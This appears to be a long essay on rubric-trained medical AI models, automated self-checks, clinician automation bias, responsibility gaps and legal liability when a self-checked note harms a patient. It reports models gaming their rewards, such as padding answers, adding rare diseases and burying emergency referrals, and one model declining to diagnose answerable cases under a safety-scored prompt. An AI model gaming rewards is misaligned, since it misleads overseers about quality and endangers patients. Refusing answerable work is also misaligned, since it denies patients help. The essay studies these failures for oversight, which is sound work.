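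A reply that contains everything scores 20, so the rubric still favours including the instruction. But training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Advice is the easier way to a higher score because a reminder to rest suits nearly everyone, while deciding which patients need an ambulance takes clinical judgment. The table compares this rubric with two possible repairs.

| Reply | Points added up | Instruction raised to 13 points | Advice counts only if the instruction is present |
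|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Instruction only | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Instruction first, then advice | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Advice first, instruction at the end | 20 | 25 | 20 |

Raising the instruction to 13 points ranks the two short replies correctly, but only until someone adds a fifth piece of advice. It is more reliable to award points for advice only when the reply also includes the instruction. Both changes still give the replies in the last two rows the same score, even though a man with chest pain may not read far enough to see an instruction at the end.

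### Reward hacking in medical training

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a model learning to cater to the preferences of the judge that trains it.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models in training crudely exploited the reward signal by adding rare diseases to every case to score higher. The judge model also favoured diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The developers responded by adding a penalty and giving the judge a stricter prompt.

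Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical prompts with rubrics. They trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weaker judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. By the end, it rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

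A better judge helped a lot, but it didn't fix the rubric. A panel of three models compared answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, it rated the trained model's answers as more complete (by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale) but less accurate (by 0.85) and much less concise (by 2.91). The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. The researchers present this as a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once.

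*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to the invented rubric. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the summed points from medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, which they call coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on the physician-agreed criteria, which they kept out of training and call appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When a parent wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the referral should not be buried in text.

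Several obvious fixes did little. A tighter length limit shortened answers by 42%, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria, along with some smaller reweighting, left it at 25.3. A strong penalty for departing from the starting model brought it back to 49.3, mostly by preventing the model from learning much. Grouping the criteria helped more, raising appropriateness to 36.8, though this was still well below the untrained model. Each group earned its points only if the answer met all of its criteria and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

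No clinician graded these answers. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect), though it did worse on complex responses. *Rubric Dropout* partly defends such evidence on the grounds that a judge with a fixed bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't make quality appear to fall while the reward rises. But a judge that disliked long answers would lower scores more as training went on, because the answers grew longer. The length test only partly answers this objection, since even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

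The measured loss in appropriateness depended heavily on the choice of judge. A judge from the same family as the one used in training scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training and 69.8 after. A developer who relied on that judge alone would have seen a modest loss alongside a large gain in coverage.

Wang and colleagues took a more controlled approach by deliberately adding a bias to the reward. They did this because they describe a judge's score as true quality plus the judge's biases plus noise, which nobody can observe separately in ordinary training. While training Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, they added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without the bonus raised this to 47.4, and training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Bonuses for certain words or for phrases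 of blessing did less harm (44.4 and 43.2), and the model never exploited a bonus for a particular format.

The score of 47.4 is some evidence that rubric training can work when the judge has no planted bias. But HealthBench was also the training task, and coverage also rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

Reward models with no written criteria can have the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a clinical counselling model trained only on such a reward peaked at 3.69 on a separate test but finished at 3.37. Its scores from two other judges also fell. When the researchers added penalties for specific faults during training, the model finished at 3.80.

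### The same effect without training

Choosing a prompt by the judge's scores can have a similar effect. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* tested a prompt that told four models to list the evidence they had and lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis if the information was insufficient. Across 1,200 pairs of answers, the GPT-5.4-nano judge labelled 49.3% of answers to an ordinary prompt as unsafe and overconfident, compared with 24.7% of answers to the new one, a fall of 24.7 points when calculated from unrounded figures. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the fall was 13.1 points.

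On 330 cases that contained enough information for a diagnosis, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 dropped 2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 dropped 7 and Grok 4.3 dropped 10. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped 58 because it declined to diagnose in 82% of cases. The safety score counted a refusal as safe even when the case was answerable, so it did not reflect this drop.

The models' behaviour did change. When the researcher kept the new prompt's section headings but told the models to commit to an answer, the unsafe share rose to 79.8%. It is less clear how much safer the answers became. In another 72 answers, chosen to include more unsafe ones, the judge flagged all six that most clinicians called unsafe, but also nearly half of the safe ones. Part of the 24.7-point change may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. The diagnosis figures are provisional too, because a single model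 scored them and no clinician checked the scores. The study's only author founded the company that paid for it.

A hospital that chose this prompt for its safety score would also have chosen the refusals, probably without knowing it. The hospital would still have made that choice, and no developer would have retrained a model.

### Who loses sight of what

When a labeller prefers one note to another, the recorded preference doesn't show whether the note was more accurate or just shorter. The doctor who later reads the scribe's notes can't tell whether follow-up instructions are missing because clinicians found them redundant or because no one looked for them. A lawyer has the same difficulty with the late-claim brief, because labellers may have preferred a flat statement of the law to a hedged one without reading the case.

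A rubric preserves more of the reasoning if the developer keeps the verdict on each criterion. A single score hides which criteria an answer met, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out. The developer decides how much to keep. The training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was instructed to return only true or false for each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judge explain every verdict, which let them sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict, but it gives an investigator a starting point.

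Training then combines the effects of all the verdicts. Each run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. That makes 153,600 answers and, at roughly 30 criteria each, more than four million verdicts. Each step adjusted the parameters produced by earlier steps, so no single verdict explains an output, and the developer knows little more than anyone else about which verdicts shaped it.

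A hospital that finds a note without the chest-pain instruction can't tell whether training taught the scribe to leave it out or whether this was a one-off slip. A court is unlikely to learn whether the note would have been complete if one labeller had chosen differently. It could learn only how the reward affects the model's behaviour on average, by having a developer retrain the model with another reward and compare the two versions. For the small model that Mahmoud and colleagues used, each run took 16 high-end processors about a day and a half, and retraining a large commercial model would take far more computing.

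Confidentiality is a different problem, because somebody has the information but withholds it. Companies rarely announce what they withhold, so it's hard to know how common this is, but it affects even researchers who publish their methods. *CURE-Med* (2026) describes the parts of the reward for a multilingual medical model, but the training relied on a closed-source reward model and on GPT-4.1 to check answers. A hospital that deployed such a system could read the reward formula without learning whose preferences had shaped the reward model. A law firm that can't find out which model checks its drafts is unlikely to find out what the developer rewarded.

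Regulators can't properly interpret a test score without knowing what the developer trained the model on. *RubricsTree* used the physician-agreed part of HealthBench for training, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept it for testing. A high score on that part is much weaker evidence if the model was trained on it. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors where their training labels came from. A court may be able to order disclosure, but only after someone has sued.

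### Does opacity leave nobody responsible?

We can know who chose a model's reward without knowing which labels produced a particular sentence. So being unable to explain why a model wrote something does not by itself mean that there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody is answerable for the output.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent whose developers first gave a small bonus for correct formatting, whether or not the answer was right. Formatting improved steadily, while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. When they gave the bonus only for correct answers, both improved. The developers could link the problem directly to a rule they had written and could change, without tracing individual training updates.

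Developers aren't always to blame for a choice that can be traced to them. A small formatting bonus looks harmless, and the first team to use one could reasonably have been surprised by its effects. That excuse gets weaker as results like these accumulate. A developer who now rewards a model by adding up points on a clinical rubric, and tests it only with the judge used in training, is taking a known risk.

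Developers can also find some of these faults before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer who had run this test would have had good reason not to train on that reward.

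Reading the rubrics is hard because there are so many criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues counted 12,956 for 500 prompts, or about 26 each. At that rate, their medical training set would contain more than 300,000, and these came from a collection that automates rubric writing. Probably no physician has read them all. The developer who decided to use them is still answerable, but there may be no author who can explain a particular criterion. Reading even a perfect rubric would not reveal the judge's mistakes in applying it.

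It is not always clear which choice caused the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to rubrics that leave out important faults, which suggests that whoever wrote the criteria is responsible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the points, which suggests that the engineers are. The second paper's results support both explanations. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised it to 34.2, though this criterion had an advantage because it was close to what the test measured. The writers and the engineers each seem to have had a fix available, and if they work for different companies, each can blame the other.

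Liability law may avoid some of this difficulty, because a court can sometimes find a product defective without an explanation of how its maker trained it. A patient who received four pieces of advice but was never told to call an ambulance might not have to prove anything about reward scores. But compensation would not explain what went wrong, and the patient may want to know whether the same thing is still happening to others. The companies involved would also have to settle who pays, and the supplier of a confidential reward model may be hard to identify.

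Responsibility is harder to assign in individual cases. Suppose an AI scribe left follow-up instructions out of 4% of notes before a change to its reward signal and leaves them out of 6% afterwards. The developer is responsible for the increase. But of every six patients whose notes now lack the instructions, about four would probably have had incomplete notes anyway, and nobody can tell which four.

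## Is a human reviewer responsible for an error the model passed?

The usual answer is that whoever signs a document is responsible for its contents. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists who use an AI scribe write that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". Lawyers hear much the same about the briefs they file.

A doctor would notice the mistakes these cardiologists report. Their scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a remark that the patient was having no fun. The missing chest-pain instruction is much harder to notice because the note reads well without it and has a green tick.

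Because she signed the note, the doctor must explain it if asked and correct it, but she isn't necessarily to blame for the omission. The evidence suggests that a conscientious doctor would often miss it, and in that case much of the blame lies with the people who designed the check and decided how much time she would have.

### Knowledge and control

Most accounts of moral responsibility hold a person responsible only if she had control over what she did and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* excused people who acted under force or out of ignorance, unless the ignorance was their own fault.

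The doctor knows that she told the patient to seek emergency care if the pain returned, but she doesn't know that the note omits this instruction. Whether she should have noticed depends partly on what she was led to believe the tick meant. If the product labels the note as checked for completeness, she has some reason to think that nothing is missing. If the hospital has told her that the rubric ignores follow-up instructions, the tick doesn't excuse her for missing the omission.

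A doctor who knew how badly such checks can perform would give a model's approval little weight. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which judge models, asked for a simple pass or fail, passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated as unsafe. But few doctors will have seen such figures for the product they use, and they can't easily produce them on their own. If the developer never measured the check's performance, or the hospital never passed on the results, that organisation is largely responsible for the doctor's ignorance.

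A doctor who reviews a note the model has passed formally has complete control over it, since she can edit it or refuse to sign it. But she didn't write the rubric used to check it or decide how many patients to book. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that buys a decision-support system reputed to outperform doctors. The clinic has its doctors review the system's output and gives them more patients, because reviewing is quicker than diagnosing. Giorgetti and colleagues expect that most doctors would come to accept whatever the system suggests, and they question whether the doctors' responsibility would then match their real part in the decision.

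A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but we blame him for setting out tired. A doctor who months ago stopped reading notes the model had passed may be to blame in the same way. But the comparison works only if she could have foreseen the danger, and months without a complaint would have suggested there was none. Patients seldom complain about omissions, because someone who never reads the note doesn't know what is missing.

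The lawyer with the late-claim brief has less of an excuse than the doctor. The lawyer can easily open the court's opinion, and reading it would reveal the error. The doctor has only her memory, which fades over a day of visits, and perhaps a recording she has no time to play.

### Do trained people catch the errors?

It is harder to argue that a reviewer should have caught an error if careful professionals routinely miss it under ordinary conditions. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it.

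*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment, which did not involve a language model. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

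Those gaps overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because they include any help from the correct ones. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and made 30% of those shown after the trust-building phase wrong. Still, when the advice was wrong, more than half of the very experienced readers' ratings were wrong too.

The 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan, who each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could all consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

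Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. Only three of those cases had flawed advice, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The training course evidently didn't protect these physicians from the errors, though the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little.

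Explanations of a model's output don't reliably protect reviewers from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews research showing that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify. Reviewers may therefore be especially likely to miss omissions, which are among the hardest things to check in a note.

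Some evidence, however, suggests that physicians don't copy a model's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which the researchers looked for signs of such copying. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The trial is weaker evidence about a wrong suggestion that a doctor accepts once a week, because a few such cases would hardly change the notes as a group.

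A failure isn't excusable just because it is common, as with speeding. But carelessness is a poor explanation for the physicians' results in the 2025 trial, because they had training in exactly this skill and knew they were taking part in a study.

*From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI scribes mostly measure time saved and the burden on clinicians, not whether clinicians review the drafts or catch errors in them. The closest evidence on this is the study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, in which physicians missed most of the planted errors.

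### What does a mark that says "checked" do?

Several studies come close, but no published trial seems to have shown clinicians or lawyers the same output with and without a label saying the model had checked its own work.

In the closest study, *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge whether answers that an AI system had extracted from science articles were correct. About 30% of the answers were wrong by design. The researchers randomly gave participants the full article, three passages retrieved to match the answer, or a model's written justification of the answer. They told the last group that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain its view, but the same model, GPT-OSS:20B, had produced both the answers and the justifications, so these participants were reading something close to a self-critique.

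They accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which makes the justification look harmless. But the published averages are enough to work out roughly how many wrong answers each group caught. If h is the share of right answers that people accept and c is the share of wrong answers that they catch, then

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − c)

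accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3c.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives acceptance − accuracy = 0.3(1 − 2c). For the justification group, this difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so c is about 0.41. The table shows the same calculation for all three groups, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group judged were wrong.

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers caught (calculated) | Seconds per correct judgment |
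|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 45.8 |
| Three retrieved passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 33.0 |
| Model's justification | 86.5% | 80.8% | 98% | 41% | 25.4 |

The justification made people quicker to accept right answers and much worse at catching wrong ones. They were unaware of this and were as sure of their judgments as everyone else. Their trust in the system that had produced the answers rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't report trusting the justification more than others trusted the article.

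The study probably exaggerates the effect of a real check. The model was instructed to justify the answer, people in that group couldn't open the article, and none of them had a patient to worry about. A bare tick might also persuade people less than a paragraph of reasons, or it might discourage them from looking at all.

Clinicians also respond to signs that an answer is supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers, rated whether each cited passage supported them, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers but changing 23 right ones to wrong ones.

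It is worrying that physicians abandoned correct answers. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These physicians had already committed to the right answer and had just read a passage that could not really have supported the wrong one.

The study was small and did not randomise how supportive the citations looked. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who was already wavering may have read the cited passage more generously. The study is good evidence that apparent support and deference go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

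A displayed score can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One randomly chosen group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both cues together, their effects can't be separated. More importantly, the rating was an average from three models of different families. If ChatGPT had rated its own answers, the light might well have been green beside its errors, because stated confidence differed little between right and wrong answers in tests by Omar and colleagues.

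There is less evidence from law than from medicine. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a stated confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. A lawyer could easily encounter such an error, but no randomised trial appears to have measured how often practising lawyers accept them.

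*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of university course materials, found that students treated an "expert-verified" label as a reason to trust the content, largely because they knew the tutor who had checked it. The paper warns that such a label can keep its effect after the checking has become cursory. A green tick from a model does not show that any such person has checked the content.

### When a check makes the record worse

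Suppose that 20 of 1,000 notes lack an important instruction, and that a doctor reading them without any automated check would catch 30% of the faulty ones. That leaves 14 faulty notes in the record. Now add a check that flags 10% of the faulty notes. It sends two back for correction and puts a tick on the other 18. If the doctor still catches 30% of those 18, about 13 remain. But if the tick makes her relax and she catches only 15% of them, about 15 remain, and the hospital would have been better off without the check. If she catches about 22%, the same number remain as without the check.

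The single-prompt method that Fox and colleagues tested did better, flagging 36.9% of the notes that had an omission, which would be about seven of the 20 here. Even if the doctor caught none of the other 13, slightly fewer faulty notes would remain than with no check.

A hospital might reasonably accept a review in which the doctor only corrects the notes that the software flags. But it would then be relying on the software to catch omissions, and it couldn't fairly present the doctor's signature as the safeguard when the software misses one.

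### If the doctor isn't to blame, is anyone?

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they control what it does. A machine that learns, he argued, follows rules that its maker didn't write and can't fully predict, so nobody has enough control to be responsible for its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

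People are often to blame for harms they could foresee only in general. Matthias is right that no engineer could have predicted that this particular note would lack that sentence, but anyone who read the rubric could have predicted that notes without follow-up instructions would pass. His argument is stronger when a model fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes a problem that fits the chest-pain case better. In the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to a harm that none of them seems to meet the conditions for blame. One example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The causes included faulty software, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early reports.

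In the scribe case, a clinician wrote the rubric for a narrower purpose, an engineer reused it, a hospital manager accepted the vendor's figures, and the doctor trusted the tick. Each can reasonably defend what they did. Nissenbaum argued that organisations let accountability lapse, partly by treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer, and that they can restore it through clear standards of care and clearly assigned duties.

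When nobody has assigned those duties, people tend to blame whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that a human with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. Accounts of the crash put much of the blame on the pilots.

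Giorgetti and colleagues apply "liability sponge", a related phrase from Elish and Tim Hwang, to doctors who supervise decision-support systems. They add that a doctor may also take the blame for a workflow the hospital designed.

Sometimes the person closest to an error really is at fault, like a doctor who, on a quiet afternoon, signs forty notes without opening them. Before calling her a crumple zone, one has to show that her control was limited.

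*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018), written with weapons and self-driving cars in mind, sets two conditions for such control. The first, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The second is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

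The chest-pain check fails the tracking condition. The instruction belongs in the record because the patient and the next doctor may need it, but the check responds only to the rubric. The doctor who signs doesn't satisfy the tracing condition if nobody has told her what the rubric covers, though the person who approved the rubric might satisfy it. On this account, adding a human at the end of the process doesn't by itself put the process under human control.

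Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding reasons, criticising character and imposing sanctions, and that these adapt to new technology as they have to other changes. This fits the chest-pain case fairly well. The patient can demand an explanation from the hospital and insist on a change even if no individual deserves blame. But some people who have been harmed want to know who was at fault, and the other practices may not satisfy them.

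In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener grants, for the sake of argument, that some AI systems create responsibility gaps. He proposes that a person can close such a gap by taking responsibility, much as a person can give permission simply by consenting. That person takes on answerability, the duty to respond to those harmed, either before or after the harm occurs. Kiener rejects an earlier proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for what an autonomous weapon does.

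By signing a note, a doctor takes responsibility for explaining and correcting it, but she does not become blameworthy for an error she had no fair chance of catching. If taking responsibility works like consent, pressure should weaken it. A signature that the software requires before a chart can be closed is then a less convincing example of taking responsibility than a hospital's medical director announcing that she will answer for whatever the scribe leaves out.

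### Could the model answer for its own mistake?

To be answerable, someone must be able to give the reasons they acted on, recognise criticism, and act differently because of it. A judge model can explain why it passed a note, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. If the hospital complains, a model that starts afresh with each note will judge the next one in the same way until a person changes the prompt, the rubric or the model. Genovese and colleagues add that a judge model has no moral stake in the outcome.

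In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List makes the best case for the opposing view, that an artificial system could itself be responsible. A company has no feelings or body, yet we hold it responsible because it can form judgments about what is right, has access to the relevant evidence and controls what it does. List argues that an artificial system could in principle meet the same conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers built them to act as moral agents, or if someone else took on the liability.

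Today's checking models are far from being responsible in the way a company can be, because they own no assets, have no officers whom a court can summon, and can't rewrite their own procedures after a failure. This objection would be weaker for a system that remembered its mistakes and changed its conduct in response to criticism. Even then, the hospital would still share responsibility, just as an employee who commits fraud remains responsible when the company is held responsible too.

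### Does a score or a critique let the doctor check the reasons?

American medical device law contains a version of the knowledge condition. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to a health professional, work from medical information and not from images or signals, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. This last requirement is meant to ensure that the professional does not "rely primarily" on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

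The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets this criterion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. It expects the developer to state the software's purpose, intended patients and inputs, and to describe in plain language its logic, the data behind it and how well it performed in testing. The professional should also see the patient information relevant to the recommendation and be told if any is missing. The FDA does not consider independent review realistic when a decision is too urgent to leave time for it.

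The criterion determines whether the FDA regulates the software as a device, but it doesn't settle who is to blame for an error. It concerns recommendations, so it doesn't directly cover a scribe that only drafts notes. But its test is useful for any automated check.

A confidence score, such as "90%" beside a diagnosis, doesn't support independent review, because it gives the doctor the model's reported confidence and nothing to review. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, by 0.19 to 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the group. If a doctor becomes more confident because the model reports high confidence, her review is hardly independent.

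Doctors can reasonably rely on blood tests without reviewing the chemistry because someone has measured how often the test is wrong, and in many cases a regulator has looked at the results. They could rely on a confidence score in the same way if its developer published how often answers at each level were right for the kind of case they are treating. But the exemption assumes that doctors will not rely on the software like this, so a developer who wants them to should expect the FDA to treat the software like a blood test.

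A self-critique comes closer than a tick to giving the doctor a basis for her review, because it contains reasons. Its value depends on whether she can check those reasons against something other than the model. "The note is complete and accurate" gives her no more to check than a tick does, but she can check "The note omits the advice at minute 14 to call an ambulance if the pain returns" against the recording in seconds. The recording is then the basis for her judgment, and the critique only helps her find the relevant part.

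A model is also least likely to write critiques of that kind unprompted, because model judges detect omissions poorly. When the critique finds nothing, the doctor has no claim to check and is in the same position as before. The FDA hasn't settled how to assess such a reviewer either. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the agency asks in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices how a machine that supervises another system should itself be evaluated.

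### What a reviewer needs

A doctor needs enough time to check the note against the evidence. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article took about 46 seconds for each answer they judged correctly. At that pace, checking a note with 20 facts would take about 15 minutes. A doctor who was present at the visit would be faster, but two minutes would give her only six seconds per fact. A hospital that allows her only two minutes has in effect decided that she won't check most of them.

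She also needs the right evidence. In that experiment, people who saw the retrieved passages caught about four in five wrong answers. But the software chose those passages by matching them to the answer, and a search based on what a note contains will not find what it lacks. To help her catch omissions, the screen should list what was said in the visit and show which items the note leaves out. The findings of Chanda and colleagues suggest that it should also show whether a source proves the claim or merely discusses the same drug or disease.

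Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who audit a judge model not see its verdict first. A hospital could do something similar in daily use by showing the model's tick only after the doctor has read the note. This may help less than hoped, since the physicians in Chanda's study wrote down their own answers first and many still gave up correct ones.

Finally, she must be free to overrule the check. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can disregard or override the output, though Giorgetti and colleagues note that it gives little detail on how oversight should work in practice. The ability to override is of little use to a doctor whose manager questions her for working too slowly. And because correcting one note doesn't help the next patient, she also needs to be able to tell someone with the power to change the rubric that it ignores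 follow-up instructions.

A doctor who has enough time and the transcript but still signs a note that omits an instruction deserves a good part of the blame. If the hospital gave her two minutes, a green tick from the model and no transcript, most of the blame belongs to the hospital, and to the developer if it sold the tick as proof that the note was complete. She still owes the patient an explanation and a corrected note.

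## Who is legally liable when a self-checked clinical output harms a patient?

In the United States, the patient's strongest claims are usually against the doctor who signed the note and the hospital that employs her, and a passed self-check gives neither much protection. The company that sold the software is harder to hold liable. In the European Union, new rules will make the vendor liable for a defective product whether or not it was careless, for software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. No reported judgment appears to address a clinical note that a language model both wrote and approved, so these answers rest on general rules and on cases about other technology.

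Suppose the chest pain returns on a Saturday night. The patient remembers that his doctor discussed this, but not what she told him to do, so he phones the on-call service. The doctor on call reads the note, finds no emergency instruction and suggests an appointment on Monday. By Monday, the patient has had a heart attack that permanently damaged his heart. A recording of the visit confirms that his own doctor told him to seek emergency care, and the software's log shows that the note passed its check.

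He could sue four parties besides the on-call doctor. The table lists the usual claims against each under American law, which is mostly state law, so the details vary.

| Defendant | Usual claim | What the patient must prove, besides his injury and its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who signed the note | Malpractice | Her care fell below that of a competent doctor in her field |
| Hospital | Liability for its employee, or its own negligence | The employee's malpractice, or careless policies or equipment |
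| Vendor of the scribe | Negligence, product liability or fraud | Careless work by the vendor, a defective product, or a false claim that he relied on |
| Developer of the underlying model | Negligence or product liability for a component | Careless work by the developer, a defective model, or a substantial part in designing the faulty product |

### The doctor who signed the note

Malpractice law compares the doctor with a reasonably competent doctor in the same field and circumstances. Another doctor usually has to testify about what that standard required. In this case the doctor gave the right advice during the visit, so the patient has to argue that a competent doctor would not have signed a note that omitted that advice.

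The passed check is evidence in the doctor's favour, but no general rule makes it a defence. Her expert could testify that competent doctors now rely on such checks for completeness, and professional custom carries more weight in malpractice than in most negligence cases. The patient's expert could answer that the accepted practice is still to read a note before signing it. That answer would be stronger if the hospital had told her that the check misses most omissions.

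Causation may be the weakest part of the patient's case. He has to show that a complete note would probably have prevented the injury. He heard the instruction himself, and a careful on-call doctor might have sent a man with recurring chest pain to hospital even with the incomplete note. But the on-call doctor's mistake doesn't necessarily excuse the first doctor, because one purpose of a medical record is to let other doctors act on it.

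### When the doctor ignores a recorded warning

Suppose the model wrote a critique stating that the note omitted the emergency advice, and the doctor signed the note anyway. The patient's lawyer would want the jury to see that critique.

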